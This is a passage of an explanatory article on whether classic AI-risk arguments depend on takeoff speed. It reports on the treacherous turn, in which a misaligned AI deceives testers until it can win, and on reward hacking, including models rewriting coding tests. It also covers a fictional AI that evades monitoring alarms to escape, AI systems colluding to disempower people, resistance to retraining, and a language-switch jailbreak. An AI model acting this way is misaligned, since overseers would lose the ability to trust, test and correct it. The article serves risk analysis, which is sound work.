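# AI Risk Premises That Do Not Depend on Takeoff Speed: Orthogonality, Instrumental Convergence and Goodhart Effects

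## The classic argument and the question of takeoff speed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers have written about it since at least 2008, and later writers usually adopt, amend or attack the version of the argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is about what happens if people build a superintelligence, a machine with intellectual abilities far beyond those of humans, without knowing how to control its goals. Bostrom expects the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence to be explosive, if it happens at all. Many researchers who share his worry have since become less sure that it will be explosive. They expect AI to improve roughly in line with past progress, and it is not obvious how much of his argument would still hold in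 that case.

Around five years after the book came out, this question surfaced in an online forum discussion about how people form their beliefs on AI risk. One participant doubted that a single project would ever leap ahead of the rest of the world, and counted this against the book. Another did not see the connection, and asked how the parts of the book about the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and Goodhart's law "assume or depend on a unipolar ...", meaning an outcome in which one actor dominates. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with other goals. Goodhart's law is roughly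 the claim that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimizes hard for it.

The doubter answered that the danger depended on takeoff speed. On this reading of Bostrom, the three ideas make it urgent to solve everything in advance only because a single project could also gain control of the world, leaving no second chance. The book compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. The doubter suggested that in a gradual takeoff the children would get firecrackers, each a little stronger than the last, and would see the explosive power grow. Somebody asked what would happen once AI could make better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The doubter thought that this could come by degrees too. Some systems would improve themselves fairly well and do some damage, and people would see the really capable ones coming.

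Someone can accept orthogonality, instrumental convergence and Goodhart effects but find them frightening only when combined with a further claim, such as a fast takeoff. Refuting that claim would make the three ideas less frightening but would not show that they are false. How much less frightening depends on the claim's role in the argument, and identifying that role requires examining each step of the argument.

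### The argument in seven premises

Bostrom does not number the steps. The chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" opens with a compact version in three parts (a first mover's advantage, orthogonality, instrumental convergence), while the case for a sudden arrival comes four chapters earlier and the trouble with specifying goals a few pages later. Collected in one place, the steps are these:

1. People will at some point build AI that far exceeds human ability.
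2. That AI will arrive suddenly, soon after machines reach roughly human level.
3. An AI of that ability could have nearly any final goal.
4. Most final goals make power useful to the agent that has them.
5. Developers will struggle to specify a goal that matches what people want.
6. One system will gain a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition.
7. A system with such a lead, and with a goal that does not match what people want, will bring about a catastrophe.

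The standard example of an arbitrary goal is computing the decimals of pi. Bostrom thinks it is technically much easier to build a machine that values only this than one that values human welfare. Such a machine could be superintelligent if orthogonality holds. If instrumental convergence holds, it would seek more matter and energy to build more computers and calculate more digits. People might interfere with this plan, and the machine could use their atoms and the many other resources they depend on. Philosophers still dispute instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough for the argument.

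Probably nobody will want a pi machine, but the premise about specifying goals explains how developers with ordinary intentions could end up with something comparable. What they want is complicated, so they train or program the system with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While the AI is weak, it can only do this by giving good answers, being pleasant and earning money, which delights the sponsor. A much more capable AI could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The goal is the same, but the optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high scores on its objective, has increased. With enough of it, the sponsor's measured happiness stops reflecting what the sponsor wanted. A Goodhart effect is this weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and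 what people want when something optimizes the proxy.

Milder cases already exist. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a program whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for points scored. It learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely. Scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want is called specification gaming, or reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a reward signal. Misalignment is the broader term for a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users want it to pursue. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how small errors in what a model learns can lead, through Goodhart effects, to instrumental convergence and loss of control, depending on whether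 optimization stays limited.

A misaligned system may be only a nuisance. "For weak agents, these things do not matter much," Bostrom writes of the two theses about goals, since weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage. A misaligned system can determine humanity's future if it gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world against all opposition. The resulting catastrophe could be extinction or human disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future.

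Readers of *Superintelligence* disagree about whether its argument needs a sudden takeoff. In the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, three premises lead to the takeover: the machine has the means to control every resource on Earth, its goals are largely independent of its abilities, and nearly all such machines want resources. The map uses self-reinforcing improvement only as a reason to think that superintelligence may arrive this century. Bales and colleagues go further and treat power-seeking and rapid self-improvement as two separate arguments. On their account, AI systems could gain power because each is so capable, but also because there are so many copies, or because people hand power over for convenience, as when a military lets software control its drones. Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, by contrast, holds that the book's conclusion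 depends on a discontinuous jump. Ben Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, no longer finds the book's central argument very compelling but still regards AI safety as a high-priority field. Rejecting a sudden takeoff should change a person's view of the risk a lot if the argument depends on it, but hardly at all otherwise.

### Speed, continuity and who leads

Near the end of the forum exchange, a participant remarked that the real disagreement seemed to be about whether takeoff would be fast or slow, and had little to do with whether there would be one power or many. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People ask at least three questions about it, often together: how fast progress is, whether it is continuous, and whether one actor or many will lead.

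Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine matches a representative human adult with access to today's information and tools to the point when a machine is vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A takeoff is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Its duration is separate from its start date, so a person could expect human-level machines to be a century away and still expect the takeoff to finish within a week. Bostrom estimates the duration from a rough ratio, in which the rate of improvement equals the skilled effort that goes into a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff but considers a fast or moderate one more likely, because the system itself would start to contribute effort and because resistance may be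 low near the human level.

A discontinuity is a jump in AI capability far beyond what earlier progress would have led people to expect. This could happen, for example, if human-level AI depends on a single idea that no one finds for years. The first machine built with that idea might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

Great speed does not require a jump of this kind, as a small model in the book makes plain. Let I be the system's ability, let people outside it supply a constant effort c, and let resistance to improvement fall as 1/I. Then ability grows as

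dI/dt = cI

and Bostrom chooses c so that it doubles every 18 months. At some point, the crossover, the system's own effort matches that of the people, and from there both count:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Within 18 months of the crossover, ability has grown a thousandfold and is heading for infinity, by which time the model no longer describes anything physical. The curve has no jump before that point, but a forecaster who had extrapolated the 18-month doubling would still be surprised. One year after the crossover, the old trend gives a factor of 1.6, while solving the equation gives about 3.8. Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on what the forecaster was extrapolating from, and some of the dispute about "discontinuous" AI is probably about that.

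The word "slow" can also mislead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff in the sense of a gradual one, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains in terms of world economic output. Output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3 percent to 19 percent and then to 100 percent, so even the middle stage would feel fast to people living through it. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that a gradual takeoff might well happen sooner, because AI would speed up AI research early on, whereas in a discontinuous takeoff it would hardly help until near the end.

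In the comparisons that follow, a sudden takeoff contains a discontinuity and is too short for people to respond to, while a slow takeoff is continuous and lasts for years or longer. This definition of "slow" is looser than Bostrom's. Many cases fall in between, and the most important is a quick but continuous takeoff.

Whether one project can get far enough ahead to take control depends on the gap between projects as well as the length of the takeoff. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the last century, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and found that the nearest rival trailed by about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Leads of that size would outlast a takeoff of days but matter little in one that took decades. In a takeoff of intermediate length, the outcome could go either way. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year,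 with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leading project starts six months before its closest rival. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. One project could therefore end up in permanent control even though the takeoff lasted a year and both projects were in takeoff at the same time.

In the comments on Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Other readers debated whether history offers any examples of a decisive advantage. Cortés and Pizarro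 each conquered an empire with a few hundred men, but smallpox and large numbers of local rebels helped them.

The bar for a decisive strategic advantage also changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI that wiped out both civilization and itself would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, though its victims would be no better off. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that even if no AI system is far ahead of the next, AI systems together may be far ahead of people, and then their values and not ours would settle the future. An argument from the gap between AI systems and people needs neither a discontinuity nor a single winner, but it does need some reason why people would fail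 to fix the systems early on.

### Independence in truth and in force

In the forum exchange, the questioner asked whether three claims are true regardless of how AI arrives, while the doubter's reply was about how much they matter. A premise is independent in truth if it is as likely to be true under a slow takeoff as under a sudden one, and independent in force if it adds equally to the probability of catastrophe in both cases. The distinction is this reference's own and is not standard in the field.

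In symbols, with P for the premise and C for catastrophe, independence in truth means

Pr(P | slow) = Pr(P | sudden)

and independence in force means

Pr(C | P, slow) − Pr(C | not P, slow) = Pr(C | P, sudden) − Pr(C | not P, sudden)

A premise can be equally likely to be true at any takeoff speed and still have less force at some speeds, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a premise is 90 percent likely to be true whichever way AI arrives. Under a sudden takeoff, catastrophe has a probability of 50 percent if the premise is true and 10 percent if it is false, so the premise adds 40 percentage points. Under a slow takeoff the figures are 15 and 5 percent, so it adds 10 points. The premise still raises the risk under a slow takeoff, but with only a quarter of the force. This difference may come entirely from other conditions, such as whether anyone has a decisive lead or whether people have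 had practice with weaker systems.

Nobody disputes that a chess program can play superbly without caring about people. In a 2014 match, the program Stockfish beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who had help from the older program Rybka, by 3.5 points to 0.5. Stockfish evaluates positions and moves, and Naroditsky's welfare is not part of that evaluation. The claim passes the test of truth because it is about programs that already exist, so no future rate of progress can make it false. It shows that great skill in a machine does not automatically bring concern for people, whether takeoff is slow or sudden. Since a chess program cannot hurt anybody, the claim adds almost nothing to the probability of catastrophe in either case, but the test requires only that the two contributions be equal. Confidence in this example should not carry over to the orthogonality thesis, which covers every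 kind of ability and nearly every goal.

It is much harder to tell whether the premise "There will be no second attempt" depends on takeoff speed. Bostrom writes in the preface that it looks as if "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The same claim appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post from the debate over Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On one reading, the claim is true by definition at any takeoff speed. If a failure counts as existential only when it rules out another try, there can be at most one, as Bostrom observes. But the definition gives no reason to expect such a failure. On a more substantive reading, the first serious failure will also be the last, so people get no useful practice on smaller ones.

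That reading may well be less likely under a slow takeoff, in which, as Bostrom describes it, people can try and test different approaches in sequence, train new experts and negotiate treaties. The force of the claim is also in doubt. Even if nobody can undo a mistake in the final, most powerful system, the mistake is less probable if people have spent twenty years repairing the same fault in weaker systems. The important comparison is then between correction time, which is the time from a failure's appearance to its repair, and the time it takes for systems to become too powerful to repair.

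None of this shows that the claim fails either part. Slow progress gives people time, but they may not use it. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay described a world in which AI accidents get worse for years or even decades. In this scenario, each accident sets off a bitter political quarrel, some countries ban the research while others speed it up, and the last accident is an existential one. The commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less confident the shorter the takeoff.

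## Eventual and sudden superhuman capability

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument are separate claims, though people often state them together. Premise 1, the eventual premise, is that AI will at some point far exceed human ability, with no date or speed specified. Premise 2, the sudden premise, is that this will happen soon after machines reach roughly human level. The sudden premise implies the eventual one, so it cannot be more probable. Christiano and many others accept only the eventual premise.

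If AI never far exceeds human ability, people can always overrule it, and a badly chosen goal is just a product fault. If AI eventually does far exceed human ability, that fault becomes dangerous. If this happens suddenly, people also lose the years they would have had to practise on weaker systems, and one system can more easily get far ahead of its rivals.

### Two gaps

In a comment on Adamczewski's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah discussed AI systems that are far ahead of people but not of one another. He distinguished the gap between AI and people from the gap between the leading system and its rivals.

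If human ability is 1 in arbitrary units and the three best AI systems stand at 100, 98 and 97, none of them can dominate the others, but all are far beyond people. If they stand at 100, 2 and 2, one system is far ahead of both people and its rivals. The premise that AI will eventually be superhuman accounts for the gap between AI and people in both cases, but not for the gap between the leader and its rivals in the second. That gap needs a sudden jump in capability or some other explanation.

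Shah was not satisfied with the obvious reply that people could fix misaligned systems early on, because the misalignment might be easy to see but hard to fix, and people might keep using a weak system that was "aligned enough" to be useful. Shah still expected people to cope, mostly from a general faith in humanity, but wanted a more specific account of how.

### What the intelligence explosion argument shows

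*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's classic argument for very fast progress. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

If all of this is right, progress will be fast once a machine surpasses people at everything. Good's argument does not show that such a machine is necessary for fast progress, so fast progress could begin earlier. The argument also leaves open whether progress speeds up gradually before such a machine exists or all at once.

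Predicting a sudden jump also requires assuming that self-improvement has a threshold. A system just below it would find a few improvements and then run out, while a system just above it would keep finding more. A nuclear chain reaction works like this, and Yudkowsky expects something similar of AI. Others think self-improvement will be gradual. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* supposes that an early coding model does 1 percent of the work of making the next AI. Later models might do 2, 5 or 50 percent, and a system that could do anything humans do would do 100 percent.

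A little arithmetic shows how the two pictures can look alike. Let AI do a fraction f of the research instantly, while people's share takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

When f is 1 percent, the gain is negligible. Research goes twice as fast at 50 percent, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. The formula has no threshold, but most of the acceleration comes as f nears 100 percent. This might look like a jump to someone watching only the speed of research, but if f rose smoothly, someone tracking it could have seen the acceleration coming. The two sides disagree about whether f will rise smoothly.

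Evolution is the usual evidence for a threshold. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans run the planet. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of such arguments by the research group AI Impacts, responds that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas.) If it had been, a slightly worse version of human ability might well have appeared earlier. It is also unclear how much of our success comes from cleverer individuals and how much from language, which lets people share what they learn.

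Another argument is that developers can copy a finished AI system at little cost, so the first human-level system could be followed by millions of copies overnight. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new program replaces a slightly worse one that also had many copies, so copying can enlarge a jump but probably cannot create one. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a sudden jump convincing, and treats the question as open.

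### How rare jumps are

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, the size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the progress came early:

size = (new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − years since the last value

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and measured their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counted discontinuities of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if the researchers judged it a clear break with the earlier trend.

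| | All (over 10 years) | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events account for all 14 large, robust discontinuities. These appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, but the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32 percent is something like an upper limit. The sudden premise also needs a jump at a particular time, around human-level AI. The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year, or about a 1 percent chance in any given decade. This figure is rough because some of the trends cover long stretches of history with few data points. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its rough guess is that about 4 would pass the stricter test, though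 even this might be too high.

Among the AI cases on the list, the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 showed no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Neither did AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

The ten events described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) better support the case for a jump. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. They relied on a newly discovered physical effect, a very large budget and a reaction that needs a critical mass. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is perhaps a closer parallel. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed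 did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. It then crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Smooth progress in one ability can therefore produce a jump in another, and the ability to run AI research without people could emerge this way. Grace adds that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

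Takeoff could be very fast even if discontinuities, as AI Impacts defines them, are rare. In Bostrom's growth model, the system is only about 1.9 years ahead of the old trend one year after the crossover. It gets ten years ahead, the threshold for a discontinuity, about four days before the curve becomes vertical. The rarity of past discontinuities is a good reason to doubt a jump, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeoff of a year or two.

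### AI research in late 2026

AI already contributes to its own development. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. It adds that an AI that can build its successor alone does not exist yet and "is not inevitable".

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurement of one part of this work. It tests how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The eight tasks include training a language model on well-chosen data, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The study recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.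 A model that takes 10 hours to reach a score that takes the expert 20 has a compute multiplier of 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it chooses experiments more efficiently than the best expert attempts. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

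This is a change of pace rather than a jump. Nine months at the new pace bring three doublings, which would have taken 42 months at the old pace, so the models end up 33 months ahead of the old trend. That is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts had written that finding one in recent AI progress would make it more likely to expect jumps around human-level AI. The change might be what a fast, continuous takeoff looks like early on, though a single benchmark with eight tasks cannot settle that.

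Whether the pace changed at all depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, and found a doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant break. One possible explanation is that scores flatten out late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher reaches the expert's score much sooner.

The tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, and much real research has neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the human standard still came from attempts with the scores visible. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a structural component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none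 either, so this is weaker evidence of a gap between models and people than it seems.

They also did not test the choice of problems worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agreed with one another on which proposal was better about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

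When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into a published forecasting model, the probability that better experimental judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last rose from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the recent pace continues and that the parts of research they did not measure improve just as quickly. In a second model, progress sustains itself under most plausible values if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only when one key parameter is in the upper half of its range. The human share limits progress here for the same reason as in the formula 1 / (1 − f).

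### Growth may slow

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it surpasses people in intelligence as much as people surpass mice. Thorstad argues that this claim needs very strong evidence, partly because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because large increases in staff and money made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

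Extrapolations to infinity also have a poor record. A 1960 model of world population growth predicted an infinite population in 2026. Grace found a similar case in the size of British warships, which by the 1860s seemed to be on course for infinity within the decade. Instead, shipbuilders took around forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of that period.

Bostrom's model assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more capable, and he supports this with the historical doubling of hardware and software performance. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad objects that doubling hardware performance does not double intelligence. He argues that over the past fifty years, each doubling of hardware performance has added less intelligence than the one before.

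Growth economists have a partial answer. Ideas may get harder to find, but if AI can do the work of researchers, the number of researchers can grow along with the economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find that growth can still accelerate without limit even when doubling the stock of machines and AI workers, with technology fixed, multiplies output by only about 1.6. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, counters that this result requires new knowledge to make up fully for the diminishing returns. TasteVal does not settle the matter, because Thorstad's claim is about progress per unit of effort, and spending on AI rose steeply over the same years.

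Most of this bears on the premise that superhuman capability will arrive suddenly. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and calculates that a quantity growing 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Slow growth delays superhuman AI for a long time but does not prevent it. The premise that it will arrive eventually fails only if progress stops near the human level, and even then a very large number of fast copies might together far exceed us.

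### Capability may not become power quickly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what the models can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, though clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they said that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. They also doubt that benchmarks show as much as they seem to. When Kapoor and colleagues first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

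Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks the main disagreement about AI risk is now over how fast human-level AI would change the physical world. Many sceptics expect human-level AI soon but think these changes will be very slow. Cotra proposes asking how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think centuries of progress might take months or even days. People who expect a "slow" takeoff think AI must first automate the factories and supply chains behind its own hardware, but that the world will still become unrecognisable within years. A sceptic might answer "one, or slightly more". Cotra does not prove any of these positions, but the question shows how far sceptics are even from people who expect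 a slow takeoff.

The kind of obstacle also matters. A clinical trial delays a company that wants permission to sell a drug, but it would not delay a system that did not seek permission. The need for factories and raw materials would delay both. The objection from Kapoor and colleagues is therefore strongest against forecasts of rapid economic change and weaker against the fear of a hostile system. Slow institutions affect when AI gains power and how much warning people have, so the objection does not really challenge the premise that AI will eventually reach superhuman capability.

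### Which parts need only the eventual premise

The orthogonality thesis does not even assume that superhuman AI will eventually be built, because it concerns only which combinations of ability and goal are possible. The claims that power is useful for most goals and that developers struggle to specify goals also apply at any speed of progress. These problems become dangerous once systems are capable enough, whether that takes a week or fifty years.

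Human disempowerment requires AI systems to become far more capable than people and to have the wrong goals when they do. The premise that AI will eventually become superhuman establishes only the first condition. If the change is sudden, people have no time to correct the goals, so any initial fault remains. Anyone who doesn't assume a sudden change has to explain why people with years of warning would leave the fault in place. One explanation is Shah's point about systems that are flawed but useful, and another is bitter political disputes after each accident.

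## Premises that relied on a sudden jump

Adamczewski finds three claims in *Superintelligence* that depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The first is that one system will gain a decisive strategic advantage (premise 6). The second is that a misaligned system will behave well until it is strong enough to win. The third is that people cannot use trial and error to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals match what people want. Other writers have tried to defend each claim without assuming a jump.

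### A decisive lead without a jump

Adamczewski thinks a decisive advantage needs a discontinuity because, when progress is gradual, the strongest rival is usually close behind.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could give one group a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He starts from Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimates that a country in that era would have needed a lead of about 30 years to conquer everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he would give the Germany of 1939 roughly a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between 3 years and 0.3 years, which is fairly common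 between technology companies.

Kokotajlo argues that a project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In a simple model, each project can use every public innovation plus the ones it has kept secret. The project with the most secret innovations is then ahead of each of its rivals, even though together they discover more. It also works slightly faster than any of them, so its lead grows. Kokotajlo thinks projects could keep their secrets for long enough, since people and institutions would not start leaking 10 or 100 times faster, and investors already let AI companies lose money for years. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks much more than one company. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

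Kokotajlo later withdrew the step about keeping the lead. The mistake, as *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains, was to confuse a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in years:

lead in years = lead in ideas / ideas the rival gains per year

Suppose the rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, a three-year lead. A decisive 30-year lead would take 3,000 ideas. If progress speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead becomes decisive, as Kokotajlo said, but it also takes 3,000 ideas because the rival now gains 1,000 a year. The leader's 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

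Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secrets. If otherwise identical projects keep everything secret, one that starts three years behind stays three years behind, even as the gap in capability grows. The three-year lead would then become decisive once the required lead had shrunk to three years. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, they speed up both projects equally, and the lead in years shrinks dramatically.

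Kokotajlo did not abandon the conclusion altogether. If 30 percent of the strategically relevant research happened in one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. The company, or AI systems that had taken it over, might capture a state through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it, since small groups have often gained control of large ones. Christiano, who doubts that a company could outmatch the world's militaries, accepts that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily. A commenter on the review suggested that leaks and spying depend on social habits, which may not speed up along with the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but could not say whether it would help enough.

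Whether Premise 6 is true therefore depends partly on takeoff speed. It is less likely under a slow takeoff, and how much less depends on how concentrated the research is and how well companies keep secrets.

Kokotajlo had also become less interested in a single winner and more worried that powerful AI systems would join forces and push people out of power. In the forum discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for explosive self-improvement), a sceptic objects that many systems are less likely to plot together than one is to plot alone. That is true of unrelated systems, but it is much less reassuring if most of them are copies of a single model, since the copies would share its faults.

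### The treacherous turn

A system that has a goal people would object to, and knows they can switch it off, has reason to behave well only until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom calls the change in behavior at that point the treacherous turn. In his illustration, early AI systems crash trucks and fire on civilians, each smarter generation causes fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Developers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, where it behaves perfectly, and they let it out. The test could not show that the system was friendly, because an unfriendly system trying to get out would have behaved the same way.

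Shah's summary of Adamczewski's essay explains why this seems to need a jump. If progress is gradual, weaker systems come first, and some will fail to hide their goals or be caught trying to deceive people. Garfinkel reaches a similar view from smooth progress in general, arguing that a dangerous problem should have earlier, milder versions that people can notice.

A clumsy stage of this sort would make testing much more informative. Suppose people think a system is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that a system with bad goals has a 1 percent chance of revealing them in each independent test. If the system passes 300 tests, the probability that it has bad goals falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If a system with bad goals would never reveal them, the probability stays at 50 percent however many tests it passes.

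If progress is gradual, AI systems will likely go through a stage when they are bad at deceiving people, but that stage could be short. Elaborate lies take skill, but a system may need very little skill to hide its goals by doing its assigned work and waiting. Systems might therefore learn to hide their goals at about the time they first have goals worth hiding, even if their general ability improves smoothly.

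It is also unclear what developers could do with a system they had caught deceiving them. They could train it until the deception stopped, but its behaviour would look the same whether its goals had improved or it had become better at hiding the old ones. One participant in the FOOM discussion predicts that training against scheming will mostly produce stealthier schemers. This is the strongest argument that a treacherous turn could happen under gradual progress, because it holds even if developers get early warnings.

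Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story along these lines. Galvanic, the company that owns its fictional AI, Sable, has kept earlier models in check with what the book calls "clever tricks". One night Galvanic has Sable think for sixteen hours, using a new method of running it on far more hardware at once. Sable's reasoning drifts into concepts that the company's alarms do not detect. The book compares this to an alarm trained on thoughts about gods throwing lightning, which stays silent when somebody thinks about electricity and air pressure. A milder failure has already happened with chatbots, which companies trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes. As late as 2024, users could get round the training by asking in Portuguese.

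Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argues in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the story depends on a discontinuity, since Sable more or less wakes up overnight with the ability and the desire to escape. Collier asks why, if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, the lessons from those models would not help to contain it. Another commenter answers that only the degree is new. In the story, AI models had been thinking about avoiding retraining since 2024, and real models have already rewritten coding tests to pass them.

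That answer defends the story by giving up part of Bostrom's original claim. If earlier models had the same thoughts and people saw them, there was a warning. Galvanic's problem is that it grew complacent after its tricks worked, which is possible but not inevitable at any takeoff speed.

Without a discontinuity, there is no good reason to expect a bad goal to go unnoticed beforehand. But good behaviour from a system that could not win a conflict with humans is still weak evidence of how it will behave once it can. This narrower claim holds up better because it is about incentives, which do not depend on how quickly the system became strong.

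### The first critical try

The third claim looks the most dependent on a jump, since gradual progress gives people years of practice on weaker systems.

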